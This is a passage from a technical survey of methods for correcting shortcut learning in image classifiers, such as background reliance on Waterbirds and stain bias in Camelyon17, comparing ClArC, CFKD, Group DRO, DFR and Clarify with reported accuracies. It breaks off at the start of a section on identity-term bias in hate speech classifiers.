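The strongest penalty gave the best maps but the worst accuracy, lower than training on labels alone. Removing the bird and training the network not to predict its class raised accuracy by 9.5 points, with a slightly worse map. Across all the trained networks, the map score explained only 8% of the variation in accuracy on these images. The link was stronger on another dataset with swapped backgrounds, where the map score explained 40%.

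### Better attributions and less tidy images

Dembinsky and colleagues guided training with input gradients only, so their results may understate how well attribution constraints work in general. Bassi and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer according to what each input contributed. They planted a number in the background of dog photographs to indicate which of 120 breeds was shown. Changing the number from right to wrong at test time lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.45 for the model trained on labels alone and from 0.94 to 0.47 for the model trained with the gradient penalty. One version of their method had an AUC of 0.905 either way.

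They also point out that a map for a single class can miss a shortcut. Suppose the logit for "shirt" is always 1, and a patch lowers the logit for "trousers" from 2 to −2. The patch changes the prediction from "trousers" to "shirt", but the map for "shirt" attributes nothing to it. Their method therefore also covers the scores of the other classes. Dembinsky and colleagues constrained only the map for the correct class, which may partly explain their weak behavioural gains. Bassi and colleagues also report a case that supports the warning about plausibility, in which a network trained to produce good Grad-CAM maps on chest X-rays learned maps that hid its use of the background. It did worse at outside hospitals than a network with ordinary training.

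The weight on the attribution objectives, λ, may also have been too small. It went no higher than 1, and the invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the prediction loss, although Ross and colleagues had advised making the two about equal. But Dembinsky and colleagues report that small values of λ already changed the attribution maps and that larger ones had little further effect, so raising λ more might have left the same loopholes. The combined objective may also have been poorly weighted, because they reused the four weights they had chosen separately instead of tuning them together.

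The artificial images probably favour sufficiency, because the outline is exact and patches and backgrounds lie wholly outside it. In the chest X-rays of Viviano and colleagues, traces of the hospital could also lie inside the mask, where they would behave more like a tint. Still, altering the irrelevant region also did well on real photographs of leaves, which Heo and colleagues used to test whether a network could recognise a plant disease without relying on the background. When a single colour replaced the background, accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% from labels alone, 68.2% with the gradient penalty and 78.5% when training searched for damaging changes to the background. The best combination of perturbation and penalty reached 80.1%.

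The result was different for wildlife camera photographs with no planted shortcut. Chang and colleagues trained networks to recognise animals at some locations and tested them at new ones. The AUC was 70.2% with labels alone and 72.2% with the gradient penalty. Shuffling the background pixels gave 70.8%, and covering the animal with tiles of background gave 70.4%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the penalty's lead is uncertain, but the advantage of changing the images disappeared. Covering the animal and applying the penalty together gave the best result, 74.0%.

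## Watermarks and hospital stains: correcting an image classifier after training

Replacing the irrelevant part of an image requires an outline of the relevant part, but no outline can separate a tumour from a stain that colours the whole slide. Retraining a large network from scratch can also cost too much, as Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.) Several methods therefore correct a biased classifier after training, without any marked pixels.

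Delzer and Bender compared three such methods, all of which use explanations, with two that use none. They used five image collections:

| Dataset | Classes | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Small square, dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Celebrity faces, smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond | Celebrity faces, blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue with or without breast cancer | Hospital, visible in the colour of the stain |
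| Follicles | Rat ovarian follicles, primordial or growing | Size of the follicle |

For every collection except Follicles, they drew 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings. They made two versions of each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the class in 98% of images, so each of the two groups of exceptions has 8 training and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values of the shortcut (for instance, half the healthy tissue comes from each hospital), and 98% of the other class has one value. This leaves a single minority group, again with 8 training and 2 validation images. Follicles has 1,507 images, about 18% of which are exceptions to the link between size and class.

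A ResNet-18 trained on labels alone usually got every training image right, including the exceptions, but it got only 1.8% of the worst group right on new images from symmetric Squares. It had evidently memorised the few exceptions and used the background for everything else, much like the logistic regression that Puli and colleagues trained with many noise features.

### Finding the shortcut inside the network

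Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its *activations*. Anders and colleagues assume that at some layer the shortcut corresponds to a single direction in these activations. Their family of methods, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), estimates that direction from images that someone has sorted by whether they contain the shortcut. One estimate is

v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

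where a is the list of activations and q is 1 for images with the shortcut and 0 for the rest. The original method instead trained a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of image and used its weights as v. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, planted shortcuts in images and measured how the activations actually changed. The covariance estimate had a similarity of over 90% with the average change, while the linear classifiers stayed below 60%.

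All the images used for the estimate should come from one class, as the two-feature example shows. Across both classes, x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together, so the covariance points along (1, 3). Removing that direction from a model with weights (0.4, 1.2) would remove its entire logit. Within one class, x₁ is constant, so the estimate is (0, 1), which is the background alone. This only works if some class contains images both with and without the shortcut.

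*Projective ClArC* (P-ClArC) adds a layer that gives every image the same amount of the shortcut:

a′ = a − v(v·a) + v(v·z)

Here v has length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the shortcut. In the example, if z has a background value of 0, the logit becomes 0.4x₁, which gives the right class for every image, though with a probability of only 0.60. If images with a background value of −3 are treated as the ones without the shortcut, the logit becomes 0.4x₁ − 3.6 and the model predicts −1 for every image. Some images have no watermark, but neither hospital's stain is a natural choice for zero, so Delzer and Bender also retrained the layers after the projection.

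The projection also deletes any useful information that lies along v. In one experiment by Dreyer and colleagues, a network learned to judge hair colour partly from shirt collars. Projection lowered its accuracy on ordinary test images from 93.7% to 56.6%.

Their alternative, *Right Reason ClArC* (RR-ClArC), retrains the network with a penalty:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · (∇ₐ f(a) · v)²

The gradient ∇ₐ f(a) measures how the output f responds to each activation, so the penalty is large if moving along v changes the output. In the two-feature example, the penalty equals w₂², the explanation loss from the first section. It works like the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, but applies to an internal direction instead of marked pixels. Pahde and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on skin images and brightened chest X-rays. The layers that produce the activations a must stay frozen,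 or the shortcut could move to a different direction.

Dreyer and colleagues also tested RR-ClArC on brightness, using hand X-rays that they brightened for one age group in training and for all ages in testing. The pixel penalty left accuracy at 49.8%, while RR-ClArC raised it to 77.7%. RR-ClArC's penalty can also apply to one class only. For example, a timestamp should not lead a network to classify an image as a fish, but it may reasonably help the network recognise a digital clock, and plain projection removes the timestamp for both classes. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) proposes applying a condition to each image and projecting out only the shortcuts that the condition selects.

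### Editing an image until the answer changes

ClArC needs someone to know the shortcut and sort images by it, whereas *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) needs only a judgment of whether an edited image still belongs to its original class. Work on the follicle data led to the method. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) found that heatmaps of a follicle detector did not highlight the cell layers that distinguish the two stages, and did not reveal what the network used instead. When they edited images until a classifier changed its answer, the follicles became larger or smaller, a change that heatmaps can't easily show because size has no location.

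The method, in the version that Delzer and Bender tested, has four steps:

1. A generator edits each image as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, in practice a human expert, compares the original with the edit and decides whether the class really changed.
3. If it did not, the edit joins the training data with the original label. If it did, the edit is of no further use.
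4. Training continues on the enlarged dataset.

The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic images by removing noise. It is needed because the smallest change that flips a classifier's answer is often invisible noise, which doesn't show what features the classifier uses. Delzer and Bender made four edits per image with a generator designed to change one feature at a time and avoid repeating earlier edits.

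Suppose a classifier with weights (0.4, 1.2) is given the image (1, 3). Changing only the background flips its answer once x₂ falls below −1/3, a change of about 3.3. Changing only the shape flips it once x₁ falls below −9, a change of 10. The smaller edit is to the background, and a realistic version of it produces the image (1, −3). The teacher sees the same animal and keeps the label +1. If we add such a copy for every image, the max-margin solution becomes (1, 0), which ignores the background.

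CFKD therefore generates the missing images of camels on grass. The explanation is the teacher's judgement that the change should not affect the class, which the teacher can make without having thought about backgrounds. Edits that really change the class are less useful because they mostly resemble images already common in the dataset.

### Two baselines without explanations

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO) needs every image labelled with both its class and its shortcut. It calculates the loss separately for each group, meaning each combination of class and shortcut, and gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high. It also adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is an adjustable constant. This addition is seven times as large for a group of 8 images as for a group of 392, so small groups get more weight. Strong weight decay makes it harder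 for the network to memorise these small groups.

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) assumes that the network has already learned the right features but that its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. DFR therefore retrains only that layer, using a small dataset with the same number of images from each group.

### Results with known group labels

The table gives average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The last row is the mean over all nine datasets, including the two not shown.

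| Dataset | Labels only | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
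| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
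| Mean of nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, and it was the only method to raise that average by more than a few points on Blond. Its lead over RR-ClArC in worst-group accuracy was small, and P-ClArC did no better than Group DRO on that measure.

The ranking also depends on the kind of image. On the three medical datasets, mean worst-group accuracy is 65.4% for Group DRO, 63.4% for RR-ClArC and 49.6% for CFKD. CFKD's advantage comes from the images of squares and faces. However, three medical datasets are a small sample, and Delzer and Bender tuned for average rather than worst-group accuracy.

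On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The edits looked realistic, and some seemed to change the cells and others the stain, as they should. But nobody knows the true class of an edited piece of tissue, so Delzer and Bender could not tell whether the classifier and the teacher had judged the edits correctly, and they found no explanation for the failure.

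The quality of the generator is one possible weak point. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual generator with three older ones. On symmetric Camelyon17, the usual generator raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%. One of the older generators left it unchanged, and the other two lowered it to 50.8% and 48.4%.

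### Which images contain the shortcut?

All the methods except CFKD require knowing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender supplied this information for the results above, then tried to obtain it with *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), a method from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). SpRAy computes an attribution map for every image, links each map to the ones most like it, and looks for clusters. If a network recognises some smiles by the mouth and others by the watermark, the maps for the two groups should form separate clusters, which a person can inspect and name.

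This worked almost perfectly on Squares. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that really had 10 members, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. On four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond, it did not produce usable labels for all the groups.

Sometimes the clusters followed a different feature. In Camelyon17, they separated out images with a black bar across them, which by chance all showed healthy tissue, and in Blond they often followed the colour of the background. The networks may well have used these features too, so SpRAy may have found real shortcuts. But Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features, so they could not measure the effect of correcting for them.

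Even the successes took considerable manual work, because standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups. Delzer and Bender tried many layers and settings, then drew the group boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have reached the same groups. The next section covers the separate problem of whether people can spot an unknown shortcut from explanations.

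Errors in the labels can undo the correction. RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on symmetric Smiling when it used SpRAy's labels instead of the true ones. On Follicles it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's accuracy. But on symmetric Squares it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, which label errors cannot explain because SpRAy's labels there were nearly identical to the true ones.

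### Tuning on two images

A more likely cause is the choice of settings. Both P-ClArC and RR-ClArC require choosing a layer and a way to estimate the direction, and RR-ClArC also requires a value of λ. The best choices differed even between two versions of one dataset. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a minority group has only two validation images, the accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

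A poorly corrected network that gets 30% of minority images right has a 0.8% chance of correctly classifying all four minority images in a symmetric validation set. If 100 such networks had independent results, there would be a 56% chance that at least one got all four right. A long search can therefore select a biased network by luck. Group DRO and DFR have few settings to tune, which may be why Group DRO's gains were so steady.

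On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC did best on the test images when the projection came after the sixth layer, but best on the validation images when it came after the first. On Follicles, where the minority groups have more than two validation images each, a different estimate of the direction would have given 81.1% instead of 76.6%. For RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels on Follicles, choosing a network by validation accuracy worked about as well as choosing one at random.

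CFKD instead uses *feedback accuracy*, the share of edits in which the teacher agrees that the class changed. It needs no group labels. In 2023, Bender and colleagues tested it on faces where the brightness of the image matched the hair colour in every training example. Feedback accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on unbiased test images, while ordinary validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction. But a teacher who misjudges the edits would distort both the training data and the score used to select the network.

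### More images, or no exceptions at all

Since 2% of the images in the symmetric datasets break the correlation, training on more labeled images should eventually correct the bias. The 2025 experiments by Bender and colleagues support this for Squares and Smiling. Networks trained on labels alone did badly with few images but improved faster than CFKD as the number grew, though they never caught up in the range tested. Some of CFKD's advantage with 800 training images is therefore that it needs fewer labels.

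They also removed the exceptions entirely, so that adding more images could not help. CFKD still worked on both datasets. The other four methods cannot be applied here, because Group DRO and DFR need images from every group and ClArC needs a class with both values of the shortcut. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that an explanation can supply information that the labels lack.

### How fair was the comparison?

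Delzer and Bender call their work a reproducibility study, but it is not an independent check of CFKD, because Bender helped devise the method and both co-wrote the 2025 paper on it. For the symmetric datasets and Follicles, the average group accuracies of CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC are identical in the two papers, so they probably come from the same experiments. The asymmetric datasets and the tests with SpRAy are new, and they include CFKD's worst result.

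The teacher is a larger concern because it gave CFKD indirect access to many images that break the correlation, while the other methods had only the 8 in each minority group. To avoid having people judge thousands of edits, Delzer and Bender used an *oracle* as the teacher, a second network trained on a version of the data with groups of equal size. In 2023, Bender and colleagues themselves called an oracle unsuitable for real use, since anyone with such data should train on it directly. The study would have been more informative if it had reported the oracle's accuracy, or what the biased network gained from copying the oracle's answers on ordinary images.

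Researchers have tested human teachers only in small experiments. In 2025, Bender and colleagues used a version of Squares where the shortcut matched the class in about 80% of images. They found that a person's judgements also corrected the network, though not quite as well as the oracle's. Telling a dark square from a bright one is easy, so this result is little evidence of how well people would judge edits to tissue images. For the follicles, the researchers acted as teachers in 2023 and judged 100 edits in each of three rounds. Later edits changed the cells instead of the size, but the researchers had no unbiased test set to measure accuracy.

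With four edits per image, CFKD would require 4,000 judgements for 1,000 images. Sorting the same images by a known shortcut would require only 1,000, so CFKD saves labour only when nobody knows the shortcut or the edits can be judged in batches. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a faster generator and a teacher that works from pre-clustered images.

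The 2025 experiments included a teacher that kept or discarded edits at random, which reduced the network's accuracy to chance. This control is harsh because it adds images to the training data with their old labels even when the edit really changed their class. A better control lets the same diffusion model vary the training images without a teacher. This raised average group accuracy on symmetric Smiling from 51.3% to 63.1%, compared with 79.6% for CFKD, so generated images alone may account for over a third of the gain. Generated images added only 4 of CFKD's 43 points on Squares and nothing on Blond, Camelyon17 and Follicles.

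The baselines were at a disadvantage. The recommended way to use DFR is to retrain the last layer on images the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender wanted every method to use the same data, so they reused 32 training images, 8 from each group. The network usually already classified these correctly, which left DFR almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, and the network classified 81.6% of them correctly. There, DFR raised average group accuracy by 10 points and had the best worst-group accuracy of any method. Group DRO also started from the finished network, though it was designed for training from scratch.

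CFKD's lead also shrinks when the network starts from better features. On symmetric Camelyon17, Bender and colleagues repeated the test with UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images. CFKD had gained 23 points with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. With UNI it gained 3 to 5 points, depending on whether they retrained the whole network or only a final layer. It finished about 2 points ahead of DFR.

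## Birds and backgrounds: correcting a classifier with a sentence

Sorting images by a known shortcut takes one human decision per image, and judging edited copies takes several. A short phrase such as "water background" could replace these decisions if a second model can apply it to every image. The usual test case is Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted on photographs of land or water, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Its training images fall into four groups:

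| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

About 5% of each class breaks the correlation, so more images of the same kind should eventually weaken the bias. But a large network can memorise 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues found that giving more weight to the worst-performing group helped only with strong weight decay or early stopping, because without them such a network already fits every group in the training data.

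### From a phrase to new weights

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface that shows a user held-out images of one class, with those the classifier got right on one side and those it got wrong on the other. The user completes a sentence describing what the misclassified images tend to contain. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, then scores how well each image matches the user's phrase. The interface reports how well these scores separate errors from correct answers, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly), and the user can try other phrases.

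For retraining, CLIP uses the phrase to split the training images of that class into those that match and those that don't. Training then minimises

loss = max(average loss on matching images, average loss on the rest)

Training changes only the network's final layer. Suppose a user writes "forest" for the waterbird class, and the classifier's average loss is 0.1 on waterbirds over water and 2.0 on those over land. In ordinary training, the land images get 5% of the weight within the class. If CLIP splits the images perfectly, the new loss is the larger average, 2.0, and the land images get all the weight until the two averages are equal. Writing "water" would give the same split with the sides reversed, so the user can name either the shortcut or its absence.

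The split can be fairly inaccurate and still help. Suppose CLIP matches "forest" to 45 of the 56 land images, but also to 106 water images. The matching images then have an average loss of (45 × 2.0 + 106 × 0.1)/151 = 0.67, compared with 0.12 for the rest. Training concentrates on the matching images, 30% of which break the correlation.

However, like Group DRO and DFR, Clarify needs exceptions to work with. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a pretrained ResNet50 on Waterbirds with and without the two minority groups. They did not test Clarify, but Group DRO uses the same kind of loss. Worst-group accuracy was, in per cent:

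| Method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Image changes of Chang and colleagues, using masks | 85.7 | 79.1 |

When the training data contained no exceptions to the spurious correlation, the two reweighting methods did worse than ordinary training, while the method with masks lost only a few points. In Clarify, then, the phrase helps training use evidence already in the labels but can't replace that evidence when it is missing.

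### What 26 people wrote

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people online who had some programming experience but did not necessarily know any machine learning. After a short tutorial, each person described the errors of two classifiers, one for Waterbirds and one for blond hair in celebrity faces, where gender is the shortcut. They took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. For the birds, many wrote "forest", "trees" or "no water", but some wrote "birds" or "eyes", which don't describe the background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

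| Training | Waterbirds | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.4 | 31.1 |
| Labels only, classes balanced | 48.6 | 65.8 |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8 | 83.7 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 88.8 |
| Group DRO | 81.3 | 89.2 |
| DFR | 78.7 | 90.6 |

The best participant did about as well as Group DRO, which needs a group label for every image. The average participant gained only 6 points on Waterbirds, and average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. The gain on blond hair was much larger, but about two thirds of it came from balancing the classes.

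These figures are also somewhat optimistic. When a participant had tried several phrases, Lee and colleagues used the one that gave the highest worst-group accuracy. A real user could not identify that phrase without group labels. The benefit on Waterbirds shrank with a stronger network. With a larger CLIP model and phrases written by one of the researchers, worst-group accuracy rose only from 79.5% to 81.8%.

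They then used the interface themselves on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Software narrowed the search to 100 classes and suggested keywords for each. They found 31 features associated with errors. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed every sliding door on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on the 31 hard subgroups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

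Part of this gain may be an artefact. They measured it on the same validation images in which they had found the failures, and almost any retrained classifier might do slightly better on images chosen because the old one failed. But the original classifier also did worse on the hard subgroup in 25 of the 31 classes on a second set of photographs, so most of the weaknesses were real. As a partial control, they retrained with keywords from an automatic method, and accuracy on the subgroups identified by those keywords fell from 45.2% to 44.3%. Some of the 31 features are not shortcuts, because they describe the object itself, such as "tea cup" for the class "cup" and "shaggy dog" for the briard, a shaggy breed.

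### One sentence or one mask per image

Based on a study that Lee and colleagues cite, a person could label about 60 handwritten digits in 2.7 minutes. Outlining the birds in all 4,795 training images would take 40 hours, assuming 30 seconds each. If exceptions are available, it is quicker to try a phrase first.

But making masks no longer requires outlining the bird in every image. Roder and Schweighofer marked the bird in only 287 images, on a coarse grid of 16 by 16 squares, and trained a small network to find it in the rest. They then pasted the birds onto backgrounds from other images. Worst-group accuracy was 92.2% even when the original data contained no exceptions. At 30 seconds per image, the marking would take under two and a half hours.

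A sentence can also produce the masks. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, gave CLIP phrases such as "a photo of a bird" and used Grad-CAM to see which parts of each training image matched. They then trained a classifier, applying Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty outside those parts. When the background matched the bird in every training image, worst-group accuracy improved by about 15 points. Here the sentence describes the right evidence, so the person writing it only has to know what the task is about and need not have noticed the shortcut.

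If a model follows instructions, a sentence may correct it without further training. Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to ignore the background when classifying the birds. It got 70.6% of its worst group right, and did much worse without the instruction. CLIP got 31.5% without training on the dataset, while most of the trained classifiers that had exceptions to learn from did better than Qwen3-VL.

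### Do people notice a shortcut they don't know about?

Clarify depends on users recognising the bias when they look at a model's errors. Many developers instead look at explanations of the model's predictions. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these explanations reveal a shortcut to people who haven't been told about it.

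They planted one of three signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Each signal appeared with only one class. They counted a model as biased if adding the signal to images of other classes switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if none of the signals did so more than 10% of the time. They then compared attribution maps with two other kinds of explanation:

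- Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a feature that the user chooses and illustrates with examples.
- Training-point rankings list the training images that most influenced a prediction.

Attribution maps of biased models highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but on tagged dog photographs, maps of models that ignored the tag highlighted it too. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.73 to 0.81 for models that ignored it and 0.71 to 0.88 for biased models. For the blurred background, the similarity for biased models was at most 0.35. Concept scores gave fewer false alarms, but someone has to think of testing for a hospital tag. Scores for the bones a radiologist would examine did not distinguish biased models from normal ones.

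In a user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Adebayo and colleagues warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
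|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the biased model. The explanations did lower its median rating from 4 to the midpoint of the scale, but training-point rankings lowered the normal model's rating just as much. Even with a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected the biased model.

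### Why errors may be easier to read than maps

Lee and colleagues had more success with people who knew less about machine learning, and one likely reason is that users could see many misclassified waterbirds next to correctly classified ones and look for what differed between the two sets. Attribution maps explain one image at a time. As Adebayo and colleagues point out, a map exposes a shortcut directly only if the user happens to pick an image that contains it and asks about the class associated with it. A map can also be unfaithful to the model, whereas the errors Clarify shows are ones the model actually made. Clarify also immediately tests a user's guess against the other errors.

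However, errors reveal a shortcut only if the held-out images include exceptions to it. A held-out set of 1,200 birds in the same proportions as the training data would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land. If a hospital tag appears on every X-ray of one class and on no others, errors won't reveal that a model relies on it, but a map could still highlight the tag.

The two studies also set different tasks. Clarify's participants knew that the classifier had a weakness and had to find it, while participants in the other study who received no warning had to give an overall verdict. Forests and lakes are easy to see, and Lee and colleagues report that some users found only very conspicuous features. Neither study showed both errors and maps for the same classifier, so it is still uncertain how much the display itself matters.

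### Letting a language model supply the reason

Two methods from 2026 avoid the problem of noticing the shortcut by taking their guidance from language models. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, ask GPT-4o-mini for visible features of each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A segmentation model outlines these features in the training images. The method then adjusts a pretrained classifier on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, using layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a relevance Φ between 0 and 1 for each part of the image:

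loss = 0.8 · [0.5 · mean(−log Φ) inside + 1.2 · mean(−log(1 − Φ)) outside] + 0.2 · classification loss

The classification loss uses the network's own predictions as targets to keep training from disrupting them. People provide only the class names and labels, and don't mark images or write reasons.

On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, accuracy averaged over four networks rose by 7.3 points for the classes used in training and by 8.0 points for the other classes, so the networks had not just learned features of particular classes. Elisha and colleagues don't break down their results by bird and background, and these test sets differ from ImageNet in many ways, so the gains don't show which shortcuts the networks relied on less.

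They argue that outlines of features work better than outlines of whole objects. One network scored 26.1% on ImageNet-A with feature outlines and 24.1% with whole-object outlines. But elsewhere they report between 24.1% and 27.9% for the same network with feature outlines, so this difference may not mean much. Dropping the term for relevance outside the outlines cut accuracy from 24.1% to 19.1%, while dropping the term for relevance inside them left it unchanged, so on this test set, at least, the benefit came from discouraging the network from relying on evidence outside the outlines.

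A language model can also give a biased reason. Elisha and colleagues see an advantage in features that lie outside the object, and mention water as evidence for a duck. On Waterbirds, water is the shortcut, so using that feature would mark the shortcut as the right evidence.

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, use no masks. Their explicit method turns one description of each class into a vector with a frozen language model. For each pair of images in a batch of N, it compares the similarity of the image features, Sᵥ, with the similarity of the two class descriptions, Sₗ:

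loss = classification loss + λ · (1/N²) · Σ (Sᵥ − Sₗ)²

With two classes, the descriptions supply only one number, the similarity between the classes. If it is 0.6, the target similarity is 1 for two waterbirds and 0.6 for a waterbird and a landbird. A network that used only the background would meet these targets for every pair in which both birds appear on their usual backgrounds. The text therefore can't specify that the network should use the bird rather than the background.

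The implicit method passes the image features through a frozen block of a language model before the final classifier, and uses no descriptions. The table shows the accuracy of both methods by group, in per cent. In the face dataset, the task is to recognise gender, and hair colour is the shortcut.

| Group | Labels only | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 95.3 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
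| Waterbird on water | 77.0 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| Landbird on water | 40.8 | 47.6 | 46.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Man, not blond | 94.7 | 96.3 | 97.9 |
| Woman, blond | 92.2 | 95.2 | 96.8 |
| Man, blond | 56.4 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| Woman, not blond | 27.7 | 47.7 | 53.8 |

Both methods helped every group, and the gains on faces were large. But the networks still misclassified about four in five waterbirds on land, whereas the pretrained network of Roder and Schweighofer correctly classified 74.9% of its worst group using only labels.

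The controls suggest that language explains only part of the improvement. On faces, the explicit method raised overall accuracy from 61.3% to 72.1%. Accuracy still rose to 67.3%, more than half of that gain, when the language model had random weights, and to 68.9% when the descriptions were shuffled. The implicit method reached 75.9%, and 70.9% after Gowda and colleagues scrambled the language block's weights. It therefore kept about two thirds of its gain without what the block had learned from text.

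## Hate speech detection: identity terms and unequal error rates

Websites use classifiers to look for hate speech and other abuse in far more posts than people could read. These classifiers often use *identity terms*, words that name a social group, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "black", as a shortcut for detecting abuse. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred among black Africans, which a classifier mistook for hate speech. A site that acts on such errors removes harmless posts by and about members of the groups the classifier is meant to protect.

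Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, name three possible sources of the bias: who uses the site, prejudice among the people who label the comments, and how developers choose comments for labelling. Hate speech is rare, so developers often search for it by keyword or collect posts from forums where it is common. Suppose 60% of the posts that mention Muslims in such a collection are abusive. A classifier that can't interpret the rest of a sentence then has some reason to flag any post that mentions Muslims, and adding posts from the same sources would leave the proportion about the same. More labels might still help somewhat, because the added posts would include more harmless ones about Muslims, and a model could learn from these how context matters. Kennedy and colleagues did not vary the amount of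 data to test this. More labels from prejudiced annotators would not help at all.

An identity term also differs from a watermark or a grey square because it is relevant. Hate speech attacks a group, so a mention of the group is part of the evidence. The correct explanation is that the word is not enough evidence on its own, which is harder to express as a penalty than an instruction to ignore the word.

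### Measuring unequal errors

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless posts that a classifier flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of abusive posts that it misses. The simplest fairness measures compare these rates between groups. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls one of them the false positive equality difference. It adds up the differences between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate, ignoring their direction. Such gaps depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a post.

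Borkan and colleagues avoid the threshold by using AUC, the probability that an abusive post gets a higher score than a harmless one. They separate the posts that mention a group from the rest, which they call the background, and compute three values:

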